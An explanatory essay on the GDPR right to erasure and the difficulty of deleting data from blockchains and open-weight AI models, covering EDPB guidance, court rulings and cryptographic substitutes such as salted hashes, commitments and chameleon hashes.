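# Erasure Rights, Immutable Ledgers and the Removal of Capabilities from Released AI Models

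## Erasure duties, shared ledgers and downloadable models

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, lets people in the European Union require an organisation to delete the personal data it holds about them. It is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company that keeps customer details in a database, for example, can comply by deleting the customer's row.

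Blockchains and open-weight AI models fit that picture badly. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and check against one another so that no single party can alter it. An open-weight AI model is a file of learned numbers that anyone can download, and the developer cannot change or delete the downloaded copies. Someone may ask for their data to be removed from a blockchain, or people may discover after a model's release that it gives real help with, say, a biological attack. In both cases, somebody has a good reason, and perhaps a legal duty, to remove something but cannot remove it everywhere.

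### What Article 17 grants

The right sits in Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal name. The duty falls on the controller, meaning the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must erase "without undue delay" if any one of six grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
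- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for the processing;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to go on, or the objection is to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase;
- the controller collected the data from a child, on the strength of consent, while offering an online service.

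Five exceptions limit the right to erasure. A controller may keep data to the extent it needs them for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It may also keep data needed for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, but only where erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it.

Article 17 makes no exception for technical difficulty. Cost and technology matter when a controller has made the data public. It must then also take reasonable steps, "taking account of available technology and the cost of implementation", to inform other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. The controller's duty to erase its own copy is therefore stricter than its duty regarding other controllers' copies, which is to pass on the request. Those controllers are responsible for erasing their own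 copies. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, adds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that a controller must tell people who ask which recipients got their data.

Stray copies complicate erasure even in ordinary record-keeping. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, published a survey of 764 controllers in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Many excluded back-ups from erasure by default without giving a justification. Some closed a person's account but kept the data behind it, believing that this was enough to comply. Others anonymised records instead of deleting them, using techniques that did not work well. Most of the controllers surveyed had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years, so the survey is better evidence of how prepared they were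 than of how they handled requests in practice.

The GDPR is under revision. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position by then.

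### Why a ledger resists deletion

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a blockchain as signed transactions grouped into blocks, with each block cryptographically linked to the one before. The link is a hash, a short string that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a quite different one. With a good formula, nobody can in practice find other data that give the same hash.

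A toy version with three blocks shows the effect. Let each block hold one payment and carry the fingerprint of the previous block. To get a block's own fingerprint, multiply the carried number by 7, add 13 times the amount paid, and keep the last two digits. The first block carries 0. (Real hashes are far longer and cover the whole content of a block, names included.)

| Block | Entry | Carried number, original | Fingerprint, original | Carried number, after erasing Ana's payment | Fingerprint, after erasing Ana's payment |
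|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana pays Ben 5 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Ben pays Carla 3 | 65 | 94 | 0 | 39 |
| 3 | Carla pays Dev 2 | 94 | 84 | 39 | 99 |

Suppose someone blanks Ana's payment in their own copy. The fingerprint of block 1 drops from 65 to 0, but block 2 still carries 65, and the mismatch reveals the change. The editor can repair block 2 by writing in the new number, but that changes block 2's fingerprint from 94 to 39, so block 3 no longer matches. Repairing block 3 makes the chain consistent again, but its final fingerprint is now 99, while every other copy still ends with 84.

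The other copies are on nodes, the computers that keep the ledger and check new entries. Nodes follow a shared procedure, the consensus algorithm, to decide which block comes next. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) describe the two common kinds. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, a new block must include the solution to a mathematical puzzle that takes a great deal of computing. Under proof of stake, which Ethereum uses, the system chooses which node makes the next block, based partly on chance and partly on how much of the currency each node holds. If two valid blocks compete, nodes usually build on the longer chain, so users treat a payment as final only after a few more blocks have followed it.

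Repairing the toy chain took a minute of arithmetic. On a proof-of-work chain, the editor would have to solve the puzzle again for the altered block and every block after it, so changing an older entry takes more work. The editor would also have to overtake a network that keeps adding new blocks.

"Immutable" therefore describes a practical obstacle. The mathematics doesn't prevent all the nodes from agreeing to drop Ana's entry, but each would have to change or delete its own copy, and the EDPB warns that some copies of the original block may survive even then. If only some nodes agree, the ledger can split into two chains (a fork), one of which keeps the entry.

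Software built on a blockchain routinely makes ordinary corrections by writing a later entry that supersedes the earlier one, as Yaga and colleagues explain, and showing users only the latest state. This is good enough for bookkeeping, but it doesn't help Ana, because anyone who looks can still find her payment in block 1.

### Chains with and without someone in charge

How much this matters to a person seeking erasure depends on who runs the nodes. On a permissionless chain, anyone may read, write or create blocks. On a permissioned chain, an authority, such as a company or group of companies, decides who takes part and on what terms. Chains are also classed as public or private, according to who has access. Most chains in use are either public and permissionless, like Bitcoin and Ethereum, or private and permissioned, as is common inside companies.

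If a shop has written Ana's name into a transaction on a chain that belongs to a consortium of retailers, it can go to the consortium, which can give its members orders and whose contracts may oblige them all to apply a correction. The blocks are still chained together, and a careless member may still have an old copy on a disk.

If the shop used Bitcoin, it runs one node at most. The other nodes belong to strangers who have no obligations to it. The EDPB accepts that node operators on some public chains take no instructions from any controller and pursue their own aims, so they may themselves count as controllers. Even then, Ana would have to find and persuade a changing group of operators, many of them outside the EU. The next section covers what the EDPB's guidelines require of controllers.

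### What a downloaded model contains

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers called weights. To produce text, software converts the words so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. During training, the software compares that prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* measures the error and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. Training repeats this process an enormous number of times.

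The weights are the expensive product of that process, and whoever has them has the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and freely modify. It avoids "open-source" because many developers release the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, which others would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

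People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it and pass it on. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of data they choose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to handle medical notes, but fine-tuning is also a cheap way to remove safeguards, such as trained-in refusals to help with weapons. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard tests often missed. A licence can forbid particular uses, but the developer has few ways to enforce it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but reports allege that Chinese military researchers used its models.

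By contrast, a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can alter or withdraw the model for every user at once, much as the consortium can for its members. It loses this ability if it publishes the weights.

Deleting data from a model's weights is also difficult because the data has no specific location there, whereas Ana's payment can be found in block 1 of the ledger. A straight line fitted to three points is a very simple model that shows why. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), the least-squares line is *y* = 2.5*x* − 2. Without the third point, it is *y* = *x*. The third point changed both the slope and the intercept but is not stored in either, so someone who has only those two numbers cannot delete it. The sure way to remove its influence is to go back to the data and refit the line without it.

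A large model has billions of weights rather than two, and each passage of training text slightly changes a great many of them. The comparison is imperfect, because models can repeat some passages word for word, and researchers can sometimes trace a concept or skill to particular parts of a network. But no index lists the weights to blank out for a given person or ability, so someone who holds a copy can change any weight but does not know which ones to change. Unlearning methods, which alter a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, are meant to address this problem.

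The European Commission allowed for the difficulty in its proposal to reform the GDPR. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a controller that finds sensitive personal data in a model should remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, notably because it would mean re-engineering the model, the controller should instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company can do that while it controls users' access to the model, for example by filtering answers. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could do it for copies on other people's computers.

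### Duties without control of the copies

The EU's highest court has dealt with a similar problem in a case that involved neither a ledger nor a model. In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it, and the copies stayed online.

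A Romanian court awarded the woman €7,000, an appeal court sided with the company, and the court hearing a further appeal referred questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the EU. That court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) held that the marketplace was a controller of the data in the advertisement. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and refuse them unless the advertiser was the person concerned, had that person's explicit consent, or could rely on another exemption. It also had to use technical and organisational measures to try to prevent other sites from copying them. Promptly deleting its own copy did not end the company's responsibility, and its heaviest duties applied before publication, when it still had the only copy.

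The shop that wrote to Bitcoin and the developer that published its weights are in much the same position as Russmedia was. Each decided to put the material into circulation, so each is the natural target for a duty, but other people hold the copies. Ledger nodes have to stay in agreement, so a node that deletes an entry no longer matches the rest. Copies of a model don't have to match, so one user can remove a dangerous ability from a copy while another user strengthens it in a different copy, and no mismatch will alert anyone to either change.

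Erasure also has a different purpose, which is to protect an individual. Ana makes the request, the controller weighs her interest against the exceptions, and the result can be good for her even if it is incomplete. If 990 of 1,000 websites take down a photograph of her, she is much better off. She may even be content with a record that stays in place, as long as nobody can connect it to her any more.

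Removing a hazardous capability protects the public, including people who do not appear in the training data. Özcan and colleagues are concerned with models that could help a motivated person of average expertise create a new pathogen or automate a cyberattack, though they had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025. If 990 of 1,000 holders delete such a model, the other ten can still use and copy it, and anyone who wanted it for an attack is likely to be among them. Reducing the number of copies may still deter casual misuse, but it does much less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

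Article 17 includes public interest among its exceptions, as a reason to keep a record that someone wants erased. With a hazardous model, public interest is the main reason for removal, but it is also a reason against it, because open weights support research and give more people access to powerful tools.

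## What data protection regulators require when a record cannot be deleted

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not let a shop refuse a customer's request to erase a Bitcoin transaction containing her name on the grounds that nobody can delete it. Under the EDPB's blockchain guidelines, adopted in final form on 7 July 2026, the shop had to plan for erasure before writing anything to the chain. It must be able to delete the record or make what remains of it anonymous. If it can do neither, it should not have put personal data on the chain, unless it can justify keeping them for as long as the chain exists.

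The guidelines explain how Europe's privacy regulators read the GDPR. They are not legislation, and a court can disagree with them.

### How impossibility stopped being an excuse

The French regulator, the CNIL, set out an early official position in *Blockchain and the GDPR* (2018). It started from the premise that nobody can alter or remove data once they are on a chain. According to Inside Privacy's *The CNIL publishes report on blockchain and the GDPR*, the CNIL called a request to erase such data "technically impossible to grant".

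The CNIL pointed to ways of blocking access to data that cannot be deleted, for example by encrypting them. It thought these brought a controller closer to compliance "without resulting in strictly identical effects". It left for later examination whether this was enough, but did not conclude that the right to erasure had stopped applying. It was firmer that organisations should ask very early whether they need a blockchain at all, and should keep readable personal data off it.

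The CNIL allowed public keys, the character strings that serve as users' addresses on a chain, to stay for as long as the chain exists (Marolleau, 2018). The EDPB has since said that its limits on how long a controller may keep data also cover users' identifiers, and it doesn't accept the chain's lifetime as the default retention period. A controller that wants to keep data that long must show that this is necessary and proportionate, and document its reasoning.

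The EDPB's guidelines state that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to justify breaking the GDPR. A footnote attributes this rule to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The taskforce consisted of national regulators investigating OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its reasoning rested on data protection by design, the GDPR's requirement that controllers build in safeguards both when they choose how to process data and while they process them. A company that chooses a technology without a delete function therefore can't later use that limitation as an excuse.

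These are fairly weak sources for such a firm rule. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* points out that the ChatGPT report set out only "preliminary views", and neither the report nor the blockchain guidelines are a court judgment. The wording of the GDPR supports the rule better. Article 19 requires a controller to tell recipients of the data about an erasure, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". Article 17 has no such exception for the erasure itself. Because the two articles are so close together, legislators probably intended this difference.

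### Erasure by design

The EDPB concedes that actual deletion may be "technically impracticable" when personal data sit directly on a chain. It therefore expects controllers to comply "by design", which in practice means having a way to make the on-chain data anonymous when a request arrives. This works only if the on-chain record does not identify the person directly and the controller erases any data held elsewhere that would identify the person indirectly by means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

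Suppose two shops record sales on a public chain. The first writes the full name of a customer, Ana, into the transaction. It cannot comply with an erasure request because it has no off-chain data it could delete to make the entry anonymous. The second writes a random order number and keeps a table in its own database that links the number to Ana. When she asks for erasure, it deletes her row. The number stays on every node, but the shop can no longer trace it to her. As the EDPB observes, the entry has then lost its meaning. The nodes can still use it to check the integrity of the chain.

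Even the second shop may leave Ana identifiable, because the transaction also records the address she paid from. If she has used that address at a cryptocurrency exchange that checked her passport, the exchange can still connect the payment to her. EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering require firms to keep identity and transaction records for at least five years after a business relationship ends, so she could remain identifiable for years even if the shop deletes its table on the day she asks.

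The EDPB admits that anonymising on-chain data is difficult in practice, and recommends other tools to anyone who doesn't need a blockchain's strong guarantee of integrity. It also advises against storing personal data on a chain in encrypted or hashed form, although it discusses both techniques as ways to reduce risk.

The shop can't avoid the problem by asking Ana to agree to a permanent record at the checkout, because her consent can't restrict her right to erasure. Consent under the GDPR is also valid only if people can withdraw it, and once Ana withdraws hers, the shop must delete her data or make them anonymous. The EDPB therefore tells controllers not to rely on consent for transactions with individuals if the chain offers no way to delete the parties' data.

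The EDPB warns that if a system's designers did not plan for deletion, compliance "may require deleting the whole blockchain", including the copies that nodes hold. The consortium of retailers could take this drastic step. Its members could agree to wipe their copies and either start a new chain without Ana's entry or move to an ordinary database. On Bitcoin, nobody has the authority to order the deletion, and it would destroy everyone else's records to remove one. The guidelines do not explain how a controller could do it.

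### Who has to do the erasing

Much of the EDPB's advice is meant to keep controllers from ending up with records they cannot delete. The board wants organisations to favour permissioned chains, because these make it easier to establish who is responsible for what. An organisation that prefers another arrangement needs good, documented reasons. It should also consider whether a blockchain is appropriate at all.

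On permissionless chains, the CNIL had looked mainly to whoever decides to record the data, in this case the shop. The EDPB also considers the nodes. A node might not be a controller if it only checks that transactions meet technical criteria and that the sender can make them, and gains nothing from picking one transaction over another. It may be a controller if it has a decisive influence on the purposes and essential means of the processing. The EDPB's examples include choosing which transactions go into the next block and agreeing with other nodes to change the rules or split the chain.

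This test makes legal sense but gives Ana little practical help, because she would have to find out how each node behaves before she knew whether it owed her anything. The EDPB's remedy is to "strongly encourage" the nodes to form a consortium or another legal entity, which would then be the controller and give Ana somewhere to send her request. However, many people run nodes on public chains because no such body is in charge, and the EDPB's encouragement does not oblige them to create one.

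### Telling the other holders

Two provisions of the GDPR deal with copies that the controller doesn't hold. One of them, Article 17(2), requires a controller that has made the data public to take reasonable steps to pass on an erasure request.

When a controller erases data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty applies whether or not the controller also made the data public.

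The consortium can meet both duties by sending a message to its list of members. The shop that used Bitcoin has no such list. It could probably rely on the exception in Article 19 for the thousands of strangers who run nodes, but it would still have to take reasonable steps under Article 17(2). The EDPB doesn't say what those steps would be on a public chain, and refers to the duty only indirectly, in a footnote citing the recital behind it.

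A sensible step would be to ask the operators of block explorers, the websites that let people search a chain without running a node, to hide the entry. If they agreed, casual searchers would no longer come across Ana's name. The shop could also publish a notice in a later transaction, which would reach every node, but the notice would be as permanent as the original entry and would direct readers to the record Ana wanted forgotten.

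### Anonymised data and data "beyond use"

Regulators accepted measures short of destruction for ordinary databases well before the EDPB wrote about blockchains. The Austrian and British approaches differ in an important way.

The *Datenschutzbericht 2018*, the annual report of Austria's Datenschutzbehörde, summarises a decision of 5 December 2018 that has become final. A customer had asked a company to erase all his data. According to the *Austrian GDPR-tracker* of the law firm Wolf Theiss, the company destroyed its contract offers and the customer's electronic contact details. It kept the customer record but manually replaced his name and address with those of "Max Mustermann", the German equivalent of John Doe, leaving the gender and date of birth unchanged. The customer complained that actual deletion had to come first and that someone might reverse the anonymisation.

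The regulator rejected his complaint. The GDPR does not define erasure, but it lists "erasure" and "destruction" as separate kinds of processing, so the regulator inferred that a controller can erase data without destroying them. Controllers may therefore choose how to erase data. They can do it by anonymisation, because the GDPR doesn't apply to data that no longer relate to an identifiable person.

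The strict test requires that neither the controller nor anyone else can restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. The regulator did not demand complete irreversibility. The company met the test with screenshots of its system and an explanation of the procedure. Wolf Theiss cautions that log files can still reveal a person's identity.

The EDPB follows the same principle when it lets controllers either erase on-chain data or make them anonymous. But the Austrian company had sole control of its database and could overwrite the name. On a blockchain, the name must be left out from the start, and no reader of the public record may be able to identify the person for as long as the record exists, even though re-identification that takes disproportionate effort in 2026 may take very little by 2046.

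The standard for anonymisation may also change. Alongside the blockchain guidelines, the EDPB opened a consultation on draft anonymisation guidelines, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a more forgiving idea, which it calls putting data "beyond use". It dates from guidance issued before the GDPR. Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012) lists four safeguards that an organisation had to meet if it could not readily delete data:

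- it does not intend to use or access the data;
- it gives no other organisation access to them;
- it protects them with appropriate technical and organisational security;
- it commits to deleting them permanently once this becomes technically feasible.

In return, the ICO would take no enforcement action over the retained data, and people lost their right of access to that data while it remained beyond use. The German blog datenschutz notizen describes a typical case for the approach, in which an organisation can't remove one record without damaging or removing others.

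The ICO kept this idea in its later advice. Its general guidance, *Right to erasure*, applies it to back-ups, which an organisation must put beyond use until it overwrites them. The ICO's *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, which covers processing for law enforcement, applies it more broadly. If deletion is not technically possible, organisations "should at least" put the data beyond use.

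In its draft guidance on blockchains and other distributed ledgers, the ICO also invites controllers to consider whether they can meet erasure requests in this way, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO issues first guidance on distributed ledger technologies*. The ICO (2025) consulted on the draft from August to November of that year. The final version was due in spring 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025). The ICO's *Distributed ledger technologies* carries a notice that the guidance is under review because of changes to UK data protection law.

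On a public chain, though, the shop would fail the 2012 conditions. It can promise not to look at Ana's payment again, but it has already given everyone else access to it. Its commitment to delete the data when that becomes feasible would be almost meaningless, because a blockchain, unlike a back-up tape, has no date on which someone will overwrite it. A private chain fits the conditions better because its members can block access to the entry, bind one another by contract and delete the entry when they next rebuild the system. On a public chain, the shop could claim to have put the data beyond use only if nobody could read them without a key and it had destroyed the only copy of that key.

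The British approach lets the holder keep data that still identify someone but restricts how they are used, whereas the Austrian approach requires that the data no longer identify anyone. Wolf Theiss reads the Austrian decision to mean that reorganising a database so that nobody can call up the record directly should not be enough. The EDPB offers no "beyond use" option either, so if a company operates in both the UK and the EU, a solution acceptable to the ICO may not satisfy EU regulators.

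### When a record may stay for good

The EDPB accepts that a controller may need to publish information for as long as a blockchain exists, and that it may then be appropriate to put directly identifying data on a public chain. The purpose must justify this, and a data protection impact assessment (a formal study of the risks to the people concerned) must first have concluded that the controller has dealt with those risks.

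EU or national law can also restrict the right to erasure. The EDPB cites laws that require a blockchain for anti-money-laundering purposes or for registers of assets such as land. Under Article 23 of the GDPR, the law must define the restriction strictly, and the restriction must be proportionate and necessary in a democratic society. A company can't create such a restriction by choosing a technology that can't delete records.

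The Court of Justice's *Manni* judgment of March 2017 concerned a permanent public record, in this case a conventional companies register. Salvatore Manni, an Italian builder, believed that properties in a tourist complex were not selling because the register showed that he had run a company that became insolvent in 1992. That company was removed from the register in 2005. A court in Lecce ordered the chamber of commerce to anonymise the entry and pay him €2,000, and Italy's Court of Cassation later referred the case to the Court of Justice.

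The Court of Justice held that people in Manni's position have no general right to have such data erased, even years after the company has ceased to exist. Creditors and others may still need to know who represented the company, and because limitation periods vary between member states, the Court could not set a date when that need ends. It also considered that the register discloses only a few items of personal data, and that people who trade through a limited company choose to do so, offering third parties only the company's assets as security.

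The judgment allows member states to provide for a case-by-case assessment, in which the registrar may, in exceptional cases, limit access so that only people with a specific interest in the information can see it. A sufficiently long time must have passed since the company's dissolution, and the person asking for the limit must have compelling reasons that relate to their own situation, which unsold properties alone were not.

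*Manni* predates the application of the GDPR but is still the best authority for defending a permanent public register. It helps blockchains less than it first appears to. The law required the Italian register to exist and determined its contents, which is not true of a shop's sales records. The remedy the Court left open also depends on a registrar who can close part of the register to the general public. A land registry on a permissioned chain could do this, but one that wrote owners' names to a public, permissionless chain could not, even for an owner with a strong case.

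### Objections and enforcement

The EDPB published its draft in April 2025 and invited comments. Some critics called the draft a ban on Bitcoin or an attack on decentralisation, and others argued that the rules could not sensibly apply to chains with nobody in charge. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB grouped the comments by theme and rejected most of the critical ones as misunderstandings of the GDPR or as outside its remit.

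| Objection or request | The EDPB's response |
|---|---|
| Wallet addresses and transaction identifiers are not personal data | They can be, if they make it possible to identify someone or single them out; it added a footnote and a glossary entry on this |
| Immutability takes precedence over the GDPR | This misinterprets the guidelines |
| Some public chains should be exempt because they are decentralised | This also misinterprets them; it granted no exemption |
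| The EDPB should recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant | It declined, but added that such methods can help to reduce risk |
| The guidelines favour permissioned chains | It kept the preference, because these chains make it easier to allocate responsibilities |
| The guidelines ban public blockchains | This is a general opinion unrelated to their substance |

The EDPB's guidelines on blockchain do not prohibit public chains, and they describe conditions under which a controller may even publish names on one. But those conditions are demanding, and an ordinary shop would struggle to show that it needs a permanent public record of its customers. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, Slaughter and May found very few changes from the draft and regretted that the final text gives no concrete examples of a lawful use of public, permissionless chains. The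 firm also wanted more guidance on when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous.

The EDPB should have answered the objection about decentralisation more fully. It has good grounds for holding that the law makes no exception for systems without a central operator, since such an exception would let anyone avoid the GDPR by giving up control. That establishes a duty, but a regulator still needs to know whom to order to remove Ana's name from Bitcoin, and how to make the order effective against node operators in other countries.

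The guidelines and the consultation report cite no case in which a regulator ordered anyone to erase data from a public chain. This suggests that such orders are rare or nonexistent in the EU, because the EDPB's members are the authorities that would issue them, and a successful one would have been a good reply to the critics. A regulator may still have tried, since national authorities do not publish all their decisions. For example, the Austrian regulator had put only seventeen decisions on complaints from 2018 into its public database by early February 2019.

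If a regulator did take up Ana's complaint, it could act against the shop much more easily than against the nodes. It could fine the shop for writing her name to the chain and forbid it to write any more customers' names there, but her own entry would still be in block 1.

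## Technical substitutes for deletion on a ledger

The main substitutes for deletion work only if the shop has kept a secret off the chain or the people who hold copies of the chain act together. A shop that expects erasure requests can avoid writing readable customer data to the chain. It can instead record something that depends on the secret, then destroy the secret when a customer asks for erasure. If the shop kept no secret, the holders must change their copies together.

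### Holding back a secret

Suppose the shop identifies Ana by a nine-digit identity number and wants to be able to prove later that a purchase was hers. It has four main ways to record the purchase.

| Technique | What goes on the chain | What the shop destroys on request | What stays on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The number in encrypted form | The decryption key and its own copy of the number | Text that nobody can read while the encryption holds |
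| Salted or keyed hash | A hash of the number combined with a secret | The secret and the number | A hash that nobody can link to the number |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | A value computed from the number and a random "witness" | The witness and the number | A value that fits every possible number equally well |
| Off-chain storage | A pointer to a row in the shop's database | The row | A pointer to nothing |

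Encryption lets the shop make an entry unreadable on every node at once by destroying the key, even on nodes whose operators would have refused to help. But the shop must destroy every copy of the key, including back-ups, and it needs a separate key for each customer, or destroying the key for Ana would make everyone's entries unreadable. Ateniese, Magri and colleagues (2017), in *Redactable Blockchain*, warn that keys are hard to manage and often leak. If someone copied Ana's key before she made her request, that person can still read her entries after the shop destroys its own copy.

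Encryption also weakens with age. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented, state-of-the-art encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the chain lasts indefinitely. It wants controllers to weigh the effort of breaking the encryption, including with future quantum computers, against the sensitivity of the data, to repeat this assessment periodically, and to plan how they would strengthen the encryption or move to another technology. The shop could re-encrypt old records in an ordinary database, but on a public chain stronger encryption would protect only new entries, because anyone can keep a copy of the old encrypted text until it can be broken.

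It is also uncertain whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data. In *Chronicle of a Clash Foretold*, Pagallo, Bassi and colleagues (2018) considered it an open question whether making data unreadable satisfies Article 17 if the data remain on the chain.

### Why a hash needs a secret

A plain hash of Ana's number is much weaker protection than encryption, even though a hash can't be decrypted. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can find the match within about a second. This works even if the hash function is sound, because the attacker guesses the input instead of working backwards from the output. Telephone numbers and dates of birth are just as easy to guess. The EDPB considers plain hashes generally insufficient for personal data on a public chain.

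The remedy is to add a salt, a random string, to the number before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. Even someone who already knows Ana's number and wants to check whether an entry is hers would have to search through these values, and trying them all at a billion hashes a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. The shop has the salt, so it can check the entry instantly by recalculating the hash. Once the shop destroys the salt, it can no longer do this, and the link between the entry and Ana is broken.

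This works only if the salt is secret. If the shop published its salt on the chain, finding Ana's number would again take a second. Websites, by contrast, commonly store password salts beside the hashes, because those salts are there to stop an attacker from cracking many passwords at once.

A keyed hash uses a secret key in place of the salt. If the shop uses one key for all its customers, it has only one secret to store, but destroying the key breaks the link for every customer. Ana's number would also produce the same hash each time, so readers of the chain could see that several purchases belonged to one person.

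The EDPB generally advises against putting hashed personal data on a chain, but it lists a keyed hash among the better ways to record a proof that data existed. The most sensible reading is that a keyed hash is preferable if the controller must put something on the chain.

Even a well-salted hash is still enough, in principle, to identify the number behind it. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>47</sup> combinations of identity number and salt, but a 256-bit hash has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so almost certainly only one combination fits the entry. Ana's protection is the time it would take to find that combination, and a serious flaw in the hash function could shorten that time.

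### Commitments that fit every answer

A perfectly hiding commitment removes this weakness. A small version shows how. Let *m* be a customer code from 0 to 10 and *r* a randomly chosen witness, also from 0 to 10. The shop publishes

*C* = 2<sup>*m*</sup> × 3<sup>*r*</sup> mod 23,

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. If Ana's code is 5 and the witness is 4, the product is 32 × 81 = 2,592, and the remainder is 16. But code 7 with witness 1 gives 128 × 3 = 384, which also leaves 16. In fact, each of the eleven codes has exactly one witness that leads to 16.

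While the shop has the code and the witness, it can show them to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. After the shop destroys both, the 16 on the chain fits every customer equally well. More computing power doesn't help, because the entry doesn't contain the information needed to tell which customer it belongs to. The EDPB therefore describes what remains as useless, since nobody can recover or even recognise the original data. The method fails if a copy of the witness survives or if the shop chose the witness predictably.

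The drawback is a weaker guarantee against cheating by the shop. In the small version, the shop could easily claim that it had committed to code 7 all along. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second witness with today's computers. A powerful quantum computer could find one for this type of commitment, which might let the shop fake a proof. Even that computer could not discover whose code the shop had recorded, which is what matters to Ana.

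### Moving the data off the chain

All these techniques usually leave the readable data outside the ledger, since the shop needs to know who bought from it. The EDPB recommends keeping the data in a system the controller can edit and putting only a proof of their existence on the chain. Data filtering applies the same principle to AI models by keeping hazardous material out of their training data.

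With a simple pointer, such as the random order number discussed earlier, deleting the database row is enough to break the link. Adding a salted hash or a commitment lets others check that nobody has altered the row.

Deleting the off-chain row may not erase the data, because people with access to the database may have copied it and back-ups may still contain it. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, points out in *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024) that some systems replicate their off-chain storage across all the nodes, which brings back the original problem. Ateniese and colleagues add that it is unclear who guarantees the integrity and reliability of data held off-chain. They also consider it dangerous to store even metadata permanently, because it can reveal private details, just as a list of the numbers someone has called can without recordings of the calls. Ana's payment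 address, the amount and the time would all stay on the chain.

Pagallo and colleagues report another objection, that off-chain storage violates the principle of decentralisation by giving one party control over the data again. That is true, but that control is also why erasure works, because Ana can ask someone who is able to delete the row.

### Pruning old blocks

If the shop has already written Ana's name to the chain in readable form, it has no secret to destroy. Some nodes may delete the entry anyway. *Redactable Blockchains* (Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bitcoin's ledger had reached 650 gigabytes by July 2025. Many node operators save space by pruning, which means deleting all but the recent blocks. The AEPD notes that data can disappear entirely if everyone prunes and nobody has promised to keep the full history. Data have also vanished when participants abandoned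 a chain.

Calandra and colleagues describe schemes that let a node's operator remove or garble a sensitive item in the node's own copy of the ledger while the node still agrees with the others about the chain's logical history. This could help operators who do not want illegal material on their computers.

Pruning does little for Ana, because each operator decides whether to prune and one complete copy is enough to preserve her name. Some nodes have good reason to keep a full copy, since they need every block to check the whole chain. Pruning is therefore useful for tidying up a private chain whose members have all agreed to it, but nobody can rely on it for erasure on a public chain.

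### Chains built to be edited

Ateniese and colleagues proposed a chain whose blocks an authorised party can rewrite without breaking the links. It uses a chameleon hash, which takes a message *m* and a random number *r*, and comes with a secret called a trapdoor. Without the trapdoor, it is infeasible to find two different messages that give the same hash. With it, for any original message *m*<sub>1</sub>, its random number *r*<sub>1</sub> and any replacement *m*<sub>2</sub>, the holder can quickly calculate an *r*<sub>2</sub> such that

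CH(*m*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>) = CH(*m*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>).

The commitment formula above can serve as a small chameleon hash, with the number 8 as its trapdoor. Because 2<sup>8</sup> leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, the result depends only on the remainder of *m* + 8*r* after division by 11. The entry 5 with random number 4 gives 37, which leaves a remainder of 4. To replace the entry with 7, the holder of the trapdoor changes *r* to 1, since 7 + 8 × 1 = 15 also leaves a remainder of 4. The block's hash is still 16, so the next block still matches, unlike in the three-block chain of Ana, Ben and Carla.

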